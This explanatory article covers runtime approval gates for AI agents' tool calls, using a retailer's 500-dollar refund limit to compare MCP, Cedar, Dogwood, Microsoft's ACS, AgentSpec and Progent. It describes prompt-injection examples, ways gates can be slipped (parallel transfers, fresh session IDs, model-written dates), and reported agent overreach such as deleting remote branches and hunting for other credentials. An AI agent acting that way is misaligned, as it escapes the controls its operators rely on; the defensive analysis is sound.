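# Runtime approval gates for AI agents' tool calls, and how they differ from controls on coding agents

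## What is an agent's tool call, and where can it be stopped?

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that gives it tools, such as functions for looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. The model produces only text, and the program carries out the actions. Each action starts as a tool call, which is a structured request from the model to run a named function with given arguments. A runtime gate is a checkpoint outside the model that allows each tool call, denies it or refers it to a person for a decision before it runs. Gates suit agents that act on live systems. For agents that write software, companies rely mainly on checking proposed code changes before they go into use.

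An online retailer might let its customer-service agent refund up to 500 dollars without asking anyone. The Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a similar agent, and one of its sample rules permits refunds only under 500 dollars. A customer then asks the retailer's agent for a 750-dollar refund.

### The agent loop

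Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the steps for Claude, the company's family of models:

1. The host program, which runs the agent, sends the model its context. This holds the retailer's instructions, the customer's message, the results of earlier calls, and a description of each tool with the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call.
3. The host reads the call, runs the function and collects the output.
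4. The host adds the output to the context and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, or stops for some other reason.

The model, in Anthropic's phrase, "never runs anything on its own". For the refund, its reply in step 2 contains something like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_0193",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "A-20817",
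    "amount_usd": 750
  }
}
```

The fields follow Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The id lets the host match the result to the request, the name identifies the function, and the input holds the arguments. No money has moved yet. The call is a few lines of data in the host's memory, so an ordinary program can read it, compare 750 with 500 and discard it.

The model wrote every value in that call, which affects what a gate can safely conclude from it. AWS contrasts such values with facts about the customer that arrive in a signed login token, which the model cannot alter. A gate can still safely check the refund amount, because the refund function will pay out the same number the gate read. But if a rule refuses refunds on orders older than 90 days and takes the order date from the model's arguments, as one of AWS's sample rules does, a wrong date can let through a refund on an old order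 unless something else checks the date against the order system.

### The Model Context Protocol

The host needs some way to reach the refund system. Many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, and a client inside the host program requests the list of tools and later sends calls to the server. The refund above would reach the retailer's server as a `tools/call` request. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

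MCP specifies the format of a call but not whether the call should run. Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that the protocol has no built-in point at which anything checks a call against policy before execution. Microsoft had a reason to stress this, since it was introducing its own toolkit to fill the gap, but the specification supports the claim. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers calls, only recommends, with a "SHOULD", that a human be able to deny them. The Model Context Protocol overview includes a non-binding principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Under the page's own rules, "must" is binding only when written in capitals. The page also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

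The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement proper access controls, among other things, but it does not define this retailer's 500-dollar limit.

Servers can label their tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive", but the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) treat these labels as hints. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. The maintainers advise developers to base safety guarantees on deterministic controls, which are checks that always give the same result for the same input. According to the NSA, a server that a user has already approved can often change what it does without new approval.

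### Where software can step in

Whoever deploys the agent therefore has to add the gate, and the loop offers several places for one.

The earliest place to stop a call is the list of tools. Software can remove a tool before the list reaches the model, and AWS does this for tools that the customer's rules would block in every case. Removing the refund tool would not help the retailer, whose agent needs it for smaller sums. Microsoft's toolkit also scans the tool descriptions for hidden instructions, because those descriptions go straight into the model's context.

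The next place to stop a call is between the model's reply and the call's execution. Either the host or a gateway, a separate program between the agent and the tool servers, can hold the call there. Runtime gates usually operate at this point, and this is where the 750-dollar refund is checked against the limit. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests over the web have carried the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise a call without opening the message. The name is enough to ban a tool outright, but not to distinguish a 50-dollar refund from a 750-dollar one. A server can also mark individual arguments for copying into headers, but MCP restricts these to text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so a refund would have to be sent as, for example, an amount in cents.

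The refund function itself is the last place to stop the refund, and a developer can write the 500-dollar check into its code. AWS says such checks are more reliable than instructions to the model, but hard to audit when they are spread across many tools and services. That is a fair objection for a company with hundreds of tools, but a shop with one refund function could reasonably put the check there.

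After a call has run, software can still inspect the result before the model reads it. That is too late to stop a refund, for example, but it matters because text in the result can steer the next call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that scans tool outputs and adds a warning to the context when a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

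*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists seven points in all, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. The design also supports outcomes besides allow and deny. For example, software could change the arguments to cut the refund to 500 dollars, or roll back an action that has already taken effect.

Some tool calls don't pass through the customer's own checkpoints. Anthropic runs web search and one form of code execution on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished before the customer's application is notified. The customer can only choose whether to enable these tools.

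Wherever the gate sits, it decides whether to allow a call and enforces that decision by holding the call back until it is allowed. Tallam assigns these two jobs to separate components, which is useful because the decider can vary while the enforcement stays the same. The decider can be a policy engine that evaluates rules in a formal language, a person, or a judge model, which is a second model that assesses the proposed call.

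The two jobs can also fail separately. If someone mistakenly sets the limit to 5,000, the gate will enforce a bad decision. If the agent has another route to the payment system, it can still make a payment that the gate correctly denied. Tallam's case for the full architecture is a structural argument. The tests so far cover the core of the decision engine, which reaches a verdict in microseconds, but not live agents.

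### Mistakes, overreach and prompt injection

An agent might request a wrong 750-dollar refund for different reasons. The simplest is a mistake, where the model misread the order of a customer who paid 75 dollars. Anthropic's example of this kind of mistake is an agent that believes a shared resource is a test copy.

Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Suppose the customer wanted a replacement, and the agent sent one but also refunded the order. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents with its coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), and it deleted branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic finds this behaviour tricky to catch because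 there is no hostile reasoning to detect. The agent has understood the goal, and its steps look like sensible problem-solving carried too far.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. The customer could attach a receipt and write on it, in white text, that a manager has approved a full refund. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In this example, the attacker has no power to issue refunds and uses the agent's power to get one.

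The same trick can steal data. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol cite it as a rule of thumb. Researchers have demonstrated an attack through the description of a calendar event, using a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the danger of any one tool, such as email search, depends on what else is connected in the session.

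These categories overlap, since a successful injection also makes the agent overreach. Whether an attacker is present still matters a good deal when estimating risk, because a company can measure how often mistakes and unprompted overreach occur in ordinary use, while an attacker searches for a case that works and then repeats it. Anthropic also lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, but the company had not seen this in practice when it published its account.

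The 500-dollar limit stops the 750-dollar call regardless of its cause. But any of these causes could also produce a 75-dollar refund to the wrong customer, which the limit would allow. To catch that refund, a gate needs information that isn't in the call, such as whose order it is and what the customer requested.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an enforced rule

The retailer should probably write "never refund more than 500 dollars" into the agent's instructions. A capable model will usually comply, and the customer then gets a sensible explanation instead of a failed call.

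That sentence, however, enters the model in the same stream of text as the customer's email and the white text in the receipt, and the model generates its reply as a likely continuation of the whole. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the British agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Nothing guarantees that the model will compare 750 with 500, and how likely it is to comply depends on the rest of the text. AWS applies the same reasoning to rules that developers train into the model, and concludes that security engineers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. Microsoft reached a similar view after its own test of prompt-only rules, in which roughly one in four adversarial attempts succeeded.

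Newer systems do much better than that. In August 2026, Willison reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from an outside firm, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The models were running in Claude Code's auto mode, where a separate classifier also checks actions, so the result does not show that instructions alone are enough. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. That bound assumes the attempts were independent, but they came from only 72 scenarios, so the true rate could be higher. A small shop might accept a 0.4% risk, but that rate might also be enough for an attacker who can send ten thousand emails.

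### Operating agents and coding agents

Operating agents and coding agents go through the same loop, but their tool calls change different things. An operating agent acts on live systems and records while it works. The refund agent is one example, and when its call runs, money leaves the account. A coding agent proposes changes to software and edits files in a code repository, which stores a program's source code and its history. Each edit is a tool call.

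Suppose a coding agent wrongly raises the refund limit in the retailer's source code from 500 to 5,000. The change doesn't affect any refunds until someone merges it into the main code and deploys it. That delay leaves time for repository controls such as tests and human review. Anthropic relies on this delay in Claude Code's auto mode. Claude Code can edit files inside the project without the classifier checking them, because people can review those edits through version control, but most shell commands must pass the classifier before they run.

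In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, while customer service, sales and finance each made up no more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. The figures cover one provider, and Claude classified the calls. Coding's share is also inflated because the figures count calls rather than deployments, and a single coding task can take many edits.

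One product can be both a coding agent and an operating agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that 17% consisted mainly of operating software (deploying or configuring it, running pipelines, or monitoring systems). That share rose from 14% to 21% over the period. The terms therefore describe what an agent is doing at a given moment better than they describe a product. Claude Code is a coding agent while it rewrites the retailer's refund function, and a reviewer can still reject the change. If it runs a command against the live refund database an hour later, it is an operating agent, and code review will not stop that command.

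## How does a policy language decide whether a call may run?

A policy engine needs its rules written in a policy language, a formal language for stating who may do what under which conditions.

AWS argues that general-purpose languages are too expressive for writing policies, even though the retailer's refund rules would fit in a few lines of Python. A check written in Python might never finish, or might change something while it runs, and it is hard to prove in advance what it will do. Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation, has no loops and keeps no state between requests, so engines can evaluate its rules quickly and other software can prove properties of them.

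AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running agents. A customer stores its rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's full release in March and stressed that security and compliance teams can change the rules without changing the agent's code.

### Permits, forbids and the default

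Every Cedar rule is either a permit or a forbid. It covers a principal (who makes the request), an action (in AgentCore, the tool) and a resource (the gateway that the call passes through). A `when` clause adds conditions, and an `unless` clause adds exceptions. The two rules below adapt AWS's sample refund rules to the retailer's tool, with simplified names. The tool now also takes an order date.

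```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amount_usd < 500
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.order_date.offset(duration("90d"))
    < context.system.now
};
```

The engine denies any call that no permit matches. If a permit does match, the call runs unless a forbid matches too, because a forbid always overrides a permit. The order of the rules makes no difference. Three calls show how this works:

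| Refund | Age of order | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 30 days | yes | no | allow |
| $750 | 30 days | no | no | deny |
| $300 | 120 days | yes | yes | deny |

The engine denies the 750-dollar refund because no rule permits it, not because a rule forbids it. If a colleague later adds a rule permitting all refunds to platinum customers, a platinum customer can get 750 dollars back, since one matching permit is enough. AWS writes that its two sample rules will always deny a refund over 500 dollars, but this is true only as long as no other permit covers refunds. A retailer that wants a hard ceiling should explicitly forbid larger refunds, because no later permit can override a forbid.

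The retailer meant to allow refunds up to 500 dollars, but the sample permits only amounts below 500, so the engine denies a refund of exactly 500. Using `<=` in the condition would allow it.

### Facts from the login and facts from the model

Another of AWS's sample rules permits a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition and seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from the signed login token, but the model writes the quantity and the product types.

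As AWS says, Cedar restricts such arguments to permitted values even when the model produces something unexpected, but a permitted value can still be false. If a customer wants five items and the model writes 50, a rule that reserves the bulk rate for large orders will allow the call. The rule still serves its purpose if the tool then sells the customer 50 items. But if the tool uses the number only to calculate a price, the customer gets five items at the bulk rate.

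The order date in the refund rule has the same weakness, and Cedar can't correct it because its engine evaluates only the current request. The retailer could have the refund function look up the date itself, or use Cedar's successor, Dogwood, which allows a rule to refer to an earlier lookup.

### What software can prove about Cedar rules

Because Cedar is so restricted, a tool called Cedar Analysis can turn its rules into mathematical formulas and analyze every possible request at once, whereas testing can only try some of them.

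AWS gives examples of the mistakes it finds. One rule permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum, so it can never permit anything; the author meant "or". Another permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which is always true. One rule can also cancel another. If one rule permits refunds under 100 dollars for gold customers and another forbids refunds under 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers, the first has no effect.

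Comparing two versions of a policy is probably more useful in daily work, since most rules change over time. In AWS's example, a permit allows bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only if the order contains limited-edition products *and* exceeds 200 units. This narrows the exception, so the permit now covers more orders, even though adding a condition looks like a tightening. For example, the new rule grants a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have refused. Cedar Analysis labels the discount action "more permissive" and the refund action "equivalent", so a reviewer knows where to look.

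When a customer attaches a set of rules to a gateway, AgentCore runs the analysis over the whole set and rejects it if it has errors of this kind. AgentCore also uses the analysis when a customer describes a rule in English. A language model drafts the rule in Cedar, the service checks the draft against a schema generated from the tool descriptions, and the analysis then checks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. Any errors go back to the drafting step for correction.

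These checks cannot establish that 500 was the right number. A rule with a limit of 5,000 would also fit the schema, and it would be neither contradictory nor always true. If the retailer already had a 500-dollar rule, the comparison would at least flag the new one as more permissive. A first version has no earlier rule to compare against, so a person has to read it.

### Microsoft's rules for the whole agent loop

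Cedar determines whether a single request is allowed. Another program must decide when to call Cedar, collect the facts it needs and enforce the result. Microsoft makes this point about both Cedar and Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent engine, arguing that they are mature but include no model of an agent loop. It released the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 to standardise that missing part.

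Under ACS, the host program consults the rules at eight points: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and at shutdown. A file called a manifest specifies which rule applies at each point. The refund limit belongs at the point before the tool call.

At each point the engine evaluates a structured document. For the 750-dollar refund, it might look like this:

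```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": { "order_id": "A-20817", "amount_usd": 750 }
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "customer_tier": "standard",
    "refunded_today_usd": 0
  },
  "annotations": { "injection_score": 0.02 },
  "tool": { "name": "issue_refund", "clearance": "internal" }
}
```

The policy target is what the policy evaluates, here the arguments. The snapshot holds the host's other context, such as earlier tool calls or approvals. Annotations are results from classifiers, other models or outside services, and the last field describes the tool. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company, so a Rego rule reads the recipient from the arguments and denies the call if the address is external. Python and Node programs can load the same manifest and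 get the same verdict, so a company doesn't have to rewrite the rule for every agent framework it uses.

ACS has more verdicts than Cedar. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists five:

- `allow` lets the host proceed.
- `warn` also lets it proceed, but the host records or displays a warning.
- `deny` blocks the action.
- `escalate` sends the action to an approval system.
- `transform` replaces the target with a changed version, such as a text with the private details removed.

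The engine also fails closed, meaning it denies the call when an error occurs. If it can't evaluate the rule, the refund doesn't run. The host must also block the action if a rule returns `escalate` and the host has no approval system. An outage therefore delays some refunds instead of letting them run unchecked.

Failing closed only helps with errors that the engine can detect. The engine keeps no memory between calls, so the host must supply the complete snapshot every time. If the host reports `refunded_today_usd` as 0 when the true figure is 4,000, the engine detects no error. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* assigns the host a lot of work, including tracking where data came from if the rules depend on it.

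Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* demonstrates how such a gap arises. In its example, a bank required verified authorisation before its support agent read or changed any sensitive customer's data. The developers wrote a correct check for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services they added later never called it. Microsoft replaced the check with one Rego rule that checked the `risk_tier` field in every service's records, and the violations in its test set disappeared.

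For reads, that rule runs after the tool call, because the risk tier is in the record that the tool returns. The host can then withhold the record from the model. But the part of the rule that Microsoft published treats a record with no `risk_tier` as "standard" and applies only to tools on a list of read tools. If a new service omits the field, or a new tool isn't on the list, this part of the rule lets the record through. The same coverage gap could therefore return without the engine reporting an error. Treating a record with no `risk_tier` as sensitive would be safer, but it would cause some needless refusals.

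Some requests, such as those where a caller pressures the agent by claiming authority, have no field that a rule could check. Microsoft used a classifier for those cases.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

Researchers have built languages for agents from scratch as well. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A refund rule might read:

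```
rule @inspect_large_refund
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  amount_over_500
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event. It can be a proposed action, as here, but also a change in the environment, such as rain in front of a self-driving car, or the end of the task. The check consists of predicates, functions that return true or false, and the rule applies only if all of them return true. When it applies, AgentSpec carries out the enforcement. `stop` ends the task, and `user_inspection` lets the user decide whether to go on. `llm_self_examine` shows the model which rule it has violated and lets it plan a different step. `invoke_action` runs a predefined action, such as increasing a car's following distance.

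AgentSpec allows an action that triggers no rule, whereas Cedar denies a request that no permit covers. The retailer is therefore more likely to notice a forgotten permit in Cedar, which makes legitimate refunds fail and soon draws complaints, than a forgotten rule in AgentSpec, which lets harmful calls run.

The predicates are ordinary Python functions, so AWS's objection to Python applies to them, but they can examine almost anything, including the user's request and the steps so far. For example, before a simulated household robot pours a liquid, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. That rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios in the test set.

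Wang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o1 could write such rules. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the code-running agent and the robot, they also showed it a tenth of the dangerous scenarios and tested its rules on the rest.

The 25 rules for the code-running agent caught 87.26% of the risky code. The six rules for self-driving cars prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented it in all eight.

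The result for the robot is less clear, because the paper uses the figure 95.56% in two ways. In the abstract it is the precision of the rules, meaning the share of flagged cases that were dangerous. In the results table it is the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, but that is the recall, which the paper reports as 70.96%, so the two uses can't both be right. The paper's discussion of dangerous cases that the rules missed fits the first use better. If so, the rules rarely raised false alarms but missed nearly three dangerous cases in ten.

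When asked to protect critical configuration files, o1 wrote a rule that recognised the files in its examples but missed similar ones. A rule about lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one, and another didn't treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. The speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Some rules were too strict. Given a vague requirement not to pour liquids when the result would be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.

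OpenAI's models have improved a lot since o1, and a current one would probably write better rules. But the ban on pouring arose because the requirement didn't specify which results were unsafe, and a better model would still have to guess.

### Progent: a policy for each task

A fixed policy for a general assistant has to allow everything that any user might need, which gives an attacker many permissions to exploit. An assistant must be able to send email, for example, but not while it is only summarising the inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a model write a new policy for each task.

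Progent's rules resemble Cedar's. Each one allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks calls that no rule matches. A rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a blocked call by ending the run, asking the user, or returning a message that explains the refusal so the agent can try something else.

The model writes the initial policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any outside content. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. The new information may contain instructions injected by an attacker, so Progent checks each update with a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true.

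Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a *narrowing* if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing that P did not. Any other update is an *expansion*, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. For each tool, Progent builds a formula Φ that is true for exactly those arguments *v* that the policy allows. That is the case when no forbid rule matches them and at least one allow rule does. The solver then tests this statement:

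∀*v*: Φ<sub>P′</sub>(*v*) ⇒ Φ<sub>P</sub>(*v*)

Suppose P allows refunds under 500 dollars. An update that allows them only for order A-20817 passes the test, because P already allowed all of those calls. An update that raises the limit to 1,000 dollars fails, and a refund of 750 dollars is a counterexample. Cedar Analysis runs essentially the same check on an edited policy, but Progent runs it while the agent is working. Progent automatically applies updates that narrow the policy and waits for approval before applying those that expand it. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

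In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack, which is an expansion and needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, an update restricts posts to that name, which is a narrowing. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model follows it and proposes to allow `send_email`, the solver classifies the update as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

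This moves the decision to the approver, but the decision isn't easy, because the legitimate expansion and the malicious one both came from emails. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool result may lead Progent's update step to relax the rules. The solver prevents that from happening silently, but a careless approver can still allow it.

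In their main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated such a user by setting the approver to accept every expansion. The share of successful attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. These are good results for the policies that the model wrote, but they aren't evidence for the guarantee, because the approver never refused an expansion. It is more encouraging that only 6% of the updates in AgentDojo needed approval, since people would seldom have to decide.

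Progent also assumes that the user is honest. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the retailer's agent takes requests from customers, and some want refunds they aren't entitled to. A policy derived from the request "refund me 750 dollars" might well allow that refund. The retailer's 500-dollar limit therefore belongs in Progent's generic policies, which people write by hand and which apply to every task. Progent evaluates these first, and no task policy can allow a call that they forbid.

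### Rules that depend on earlier calls

An agent that issues ten refunds of 499 dollars to the same customer breaks neither of the Cedar rules above. Each call is within the limit, and Cedar has no way to refer to the other nine.

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for temporal policies, rules whose outcome depends on what happened earlier in the session. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Like Cedar, Dogwood denies by default, and its forbids override permits.

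To evaluate temporal rules, AgentCore keeps a record of events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* distinguishes three kinds. A *request* event contains the arguments of a call that the gateway authorises. A *response* event follows when the tool succeeds, and adds the tool's output. An *error* event means that the gateway denied the call or the tool failed. Rules refer to these events through four main operators:

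- `formerly` is true if a matching event occurred within a given time, such as the past hour.
- `since` is true if a condition has held continuously since an earlier event.
- `count` gives the number of matching events.
- `sum` adds up a field, such as the amount, across matching events.

One of AWS's samples permits a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier in the session, which stops the agent from inventing an account number. The same pattern can repair the retailer's rule about old orders:

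```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amount_usd <= 500
} when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    Action::"get_order"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.order_id: context.input.order_id,
      output.order_date: context.input.order_date
    }
};
```

The model still writes the order date in the refund call, but the date must now match one that the order system returned for the same order within the past hour, and the model can't change that record. If the model writes a false date to get around the 90-day rule, no permit matches. The retailer must also permit `get_order`, because a denied lookup leaves an error event and no response.

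#### Three transfers at once

The choice between request and response events can defeat a spending limit. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports an example from AWS's launch post in which an agent with a $5,000 cap on transfers sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. Agents often make calls in parallel, so this can happen without an attack.

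When the gateway checks several transfers before any has finished, there are no responses for a rule to add up, but a rule that adds up requests includes every transfer the gateway has already let through, plus the one it is checking.

| Transfer | Total of responses | Verdict | Total of requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, $2,000 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| 2nd, $2,000 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
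| 3rd, $2,000 | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The first rule lets $6,000 leave the account and the second only $4,000, though their text differs by one word. Adding the current amount to the total of responses would not help, because each transfer would then count as $2,000 on its own.

Counting requests can overstate spending, because a transfer that the gateway allows still counts toward the cap if the bank then rejects it. For a spending limit, overcounting is usually better than undercounting.

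AWS's samples seem open to the same problem. One uses `since` to make each approval valid for a single transfer, by permitting a transfer if none has *completed* since the last approval. If the agent sends two transfers in parallel after one approval, neither has completed when the gateway checks the other, so both would probably pass. The sample has to check responses rather than requests, because otherwise the current request would block itself. AWS advises developers to wait for one action to finish before starting another that depends on it, but the rule doesn't enforce this. A second rule that limits the number of transfer requests would prevent the problem, though it might also block a second transfer that someone had properly approved.

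#### What the history costs

Cedar needs only the current request, while Dogwood also needs a reliable log, and its evaluations can take longer as the log grows. AgentCore keeps the log for its customers. A company that runs Dogwood itself has to authenticate the events, ensure the timestamps are reliable, store everything durably and keep each customer's history separate. The history can also contain sensitive data, so someone must decide how long to keep it. According to InfoQ, AWS intends the interpreter published with Dogwood for testing, not production.

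AgentCore also limits how much history a rule can use. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists a maximum of 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and a 24-hour window. Because of that window, a rule cannot cap refunds per month.

A more serious limitation is that the rules use the history of only one session. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session's ID, and a new ID starts with an empty history. A customer who opens three chats may get three separate allowances if the retailer's software creates a new ID for each chat. AWS says a limit of this kind is "not a security control against a determined caller". A model that can only write tool calls cannot choose the ID, but one that can run its own code and reach the gateway might be able to. To enforce a limit across sessions, the retailer needs to keep the total elsewhere, for instance in the payment system.

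When a customer adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore also resets the history by ending all open sessions. New sessions start from zero, so if a retailer lowers its refund cap at noon, the new cap doesn't count what its agents paid out that morning.

The last drawback is that Cedar's formal analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, so a set of rules that includes them can't get the proofs described above. AWS gives this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar. If someone edits the refund cap and accidentally loosens it, no analysis will label the new version more permissive. AgentCore offers a log-only mode, which records what a rule would have decided without blocking anything, but it covers only the calls that occur during the trial. AWS now also offers a tool that writes Dogwood rules from plain English, and *AgentSpec*'s results with rules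 written by o1 are a reason to use log-only mode for generated rules in particular.

A company can limit the damage by using temporal conditions only where it needs them. For example, it could keep simple limits in a separate Cedar file and run the open-source analysis tool on that file before combining it with the temporal conditions.

### A verdict for "ask a person"

The retailer would rather have a manager review the 750-dollar refund than deny it, but Cedar and Dogwood can only allow or deny a request.

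Rules are easy to combine when there are only two verdicts, "allow" and "deny". If any forbid rule matches, the call is denied; otherwise one matching permit rule is enough to allow it. With a third verdict, "ask", the language would need to rank the verdicts to settle cases where one rule permits a refund and another requires a manager's approval. Comparing policy versions would also be harder, since an edit could move calls from "deny" to "ask" as well as from "ask" to "allow". Asking also takes time, and a stateless engine can't hold the call, find the manager and handle the answer, so something else has to.

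One solution is to let rules return more than yes or no. Rego rules can return structured data, so a rule in ACS can return `escalate`, and the host then waits for a decision. In AgentSpec, asking the user is one of the enforcements a rule can specify. Progent uses it as a fallback, so the rule still blocks the call, but the user then decides what happens next.

The host can also handle confirmation itself. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents that separates the actions a model proposes from those the host authorises, with permission modes and confirmation steps in between. This suits a desktop assistant whose user is at the screen, but a retailer with many agents would have to ensure that every host applied the same thresholds.

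Dogwood offers a way to keep the two verdicts and still involve a person, by treating the approval as an earlier event. A sample in AWS's guide permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came through within the previous hour. The retailer could permit refunds between 500 and 1,000 dollars on similar terms:

1. The agent requests the 750-dollar refund, and the gateway denies it.
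2. The agent calls an approval tool with the order number and the amount.
3. A manager decides, and the tool returns the decision.
4. The agent requests the refund again. The gateway finds a matching approval in the session and allows the call.

The approval must come from the approval tool's output. If the rule relied on an argument called `approved`, the model could write "true" itself. The agent's instructions should also mention the approval tool, because the agent has to know it exists.

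A rule with `formerly` leaves the approval valid for the whole hour, so the agent could issue the same 750-dollar refund twice. The single-use pattern with `since` prevents this unless the two calls arrive together. Requiring approval from two different managers is harder. AWS warns that `count` counts events, not people, so a rule that requires two approvals will accept two from the same manager.

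## How does a call wait for a person, and what makes the approval binding?

A manager might take a minute or a weekend to decide on the 750-dollar refund. Meanwhile, the retailer's software may restart, or a colleague may refund part of the same order. A human approval gate, which holds a call until an authorised person decides on it, therefore has to stop the agent, resume it later, and release only the refund the manager approved. Agent frameworks handle most of the stopping and resuming, but they leave the company to do much of the work of ensuring that only the approved refund is released.

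### Stopping the agent and saving its place

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can require approval for every call to a tool, or only for calls where a function of the arguments returns true. The retailer's function would return true for refunds over 500 dollars. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the refund then goes through these steps:

1. The model requests the refund. Before running the tool, the SDK runs the approval function, which returns true.
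2. No decision is on file yet, so the SDK records a pending approval instead of paying out.
3. At the end of the turn, the run pauses and returns a list of pending approvals along with its state.
4. The retailer's application saves the state in a database and notifies a manager. No server has to keep running during the wait.
5. The manager decides. The application adds the decision to the saved state and hands it back to the SDK, which continues the same run from where it stopped.

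If the agent requested three refunds in one turn, the manager can approve or reject one and leave the other two pending. The saved state also contains any data the application attached to the run, so OpenAI advises developers to keep secrets out of it.

LangChain's open-source agent framework has a similar mechanism. The developer lists the tools that need approval and can add conditions on their arguments. The framework saves the state under a thread ID, which the application must use again to resume. LangChain says that if developers write their own pauses, the step containing the pause restarts from its beginning when the run resumes, so any code before the pause runs twice. If that code emails the customer to say a manager is reviewing the refund, the customer gets two emails.

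MCP servers can also request a pause. Many used to keep a connection open while the person decided, and if the server restarted, the paused call was lost. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes the method that replaced this in the July 2026 version of the protocol. The server ends its reply with a request for input and a token that records its progress. The client collects the person's answer, then repeats the call with the answer and the token attached, so any copy of the server can continue from that point.

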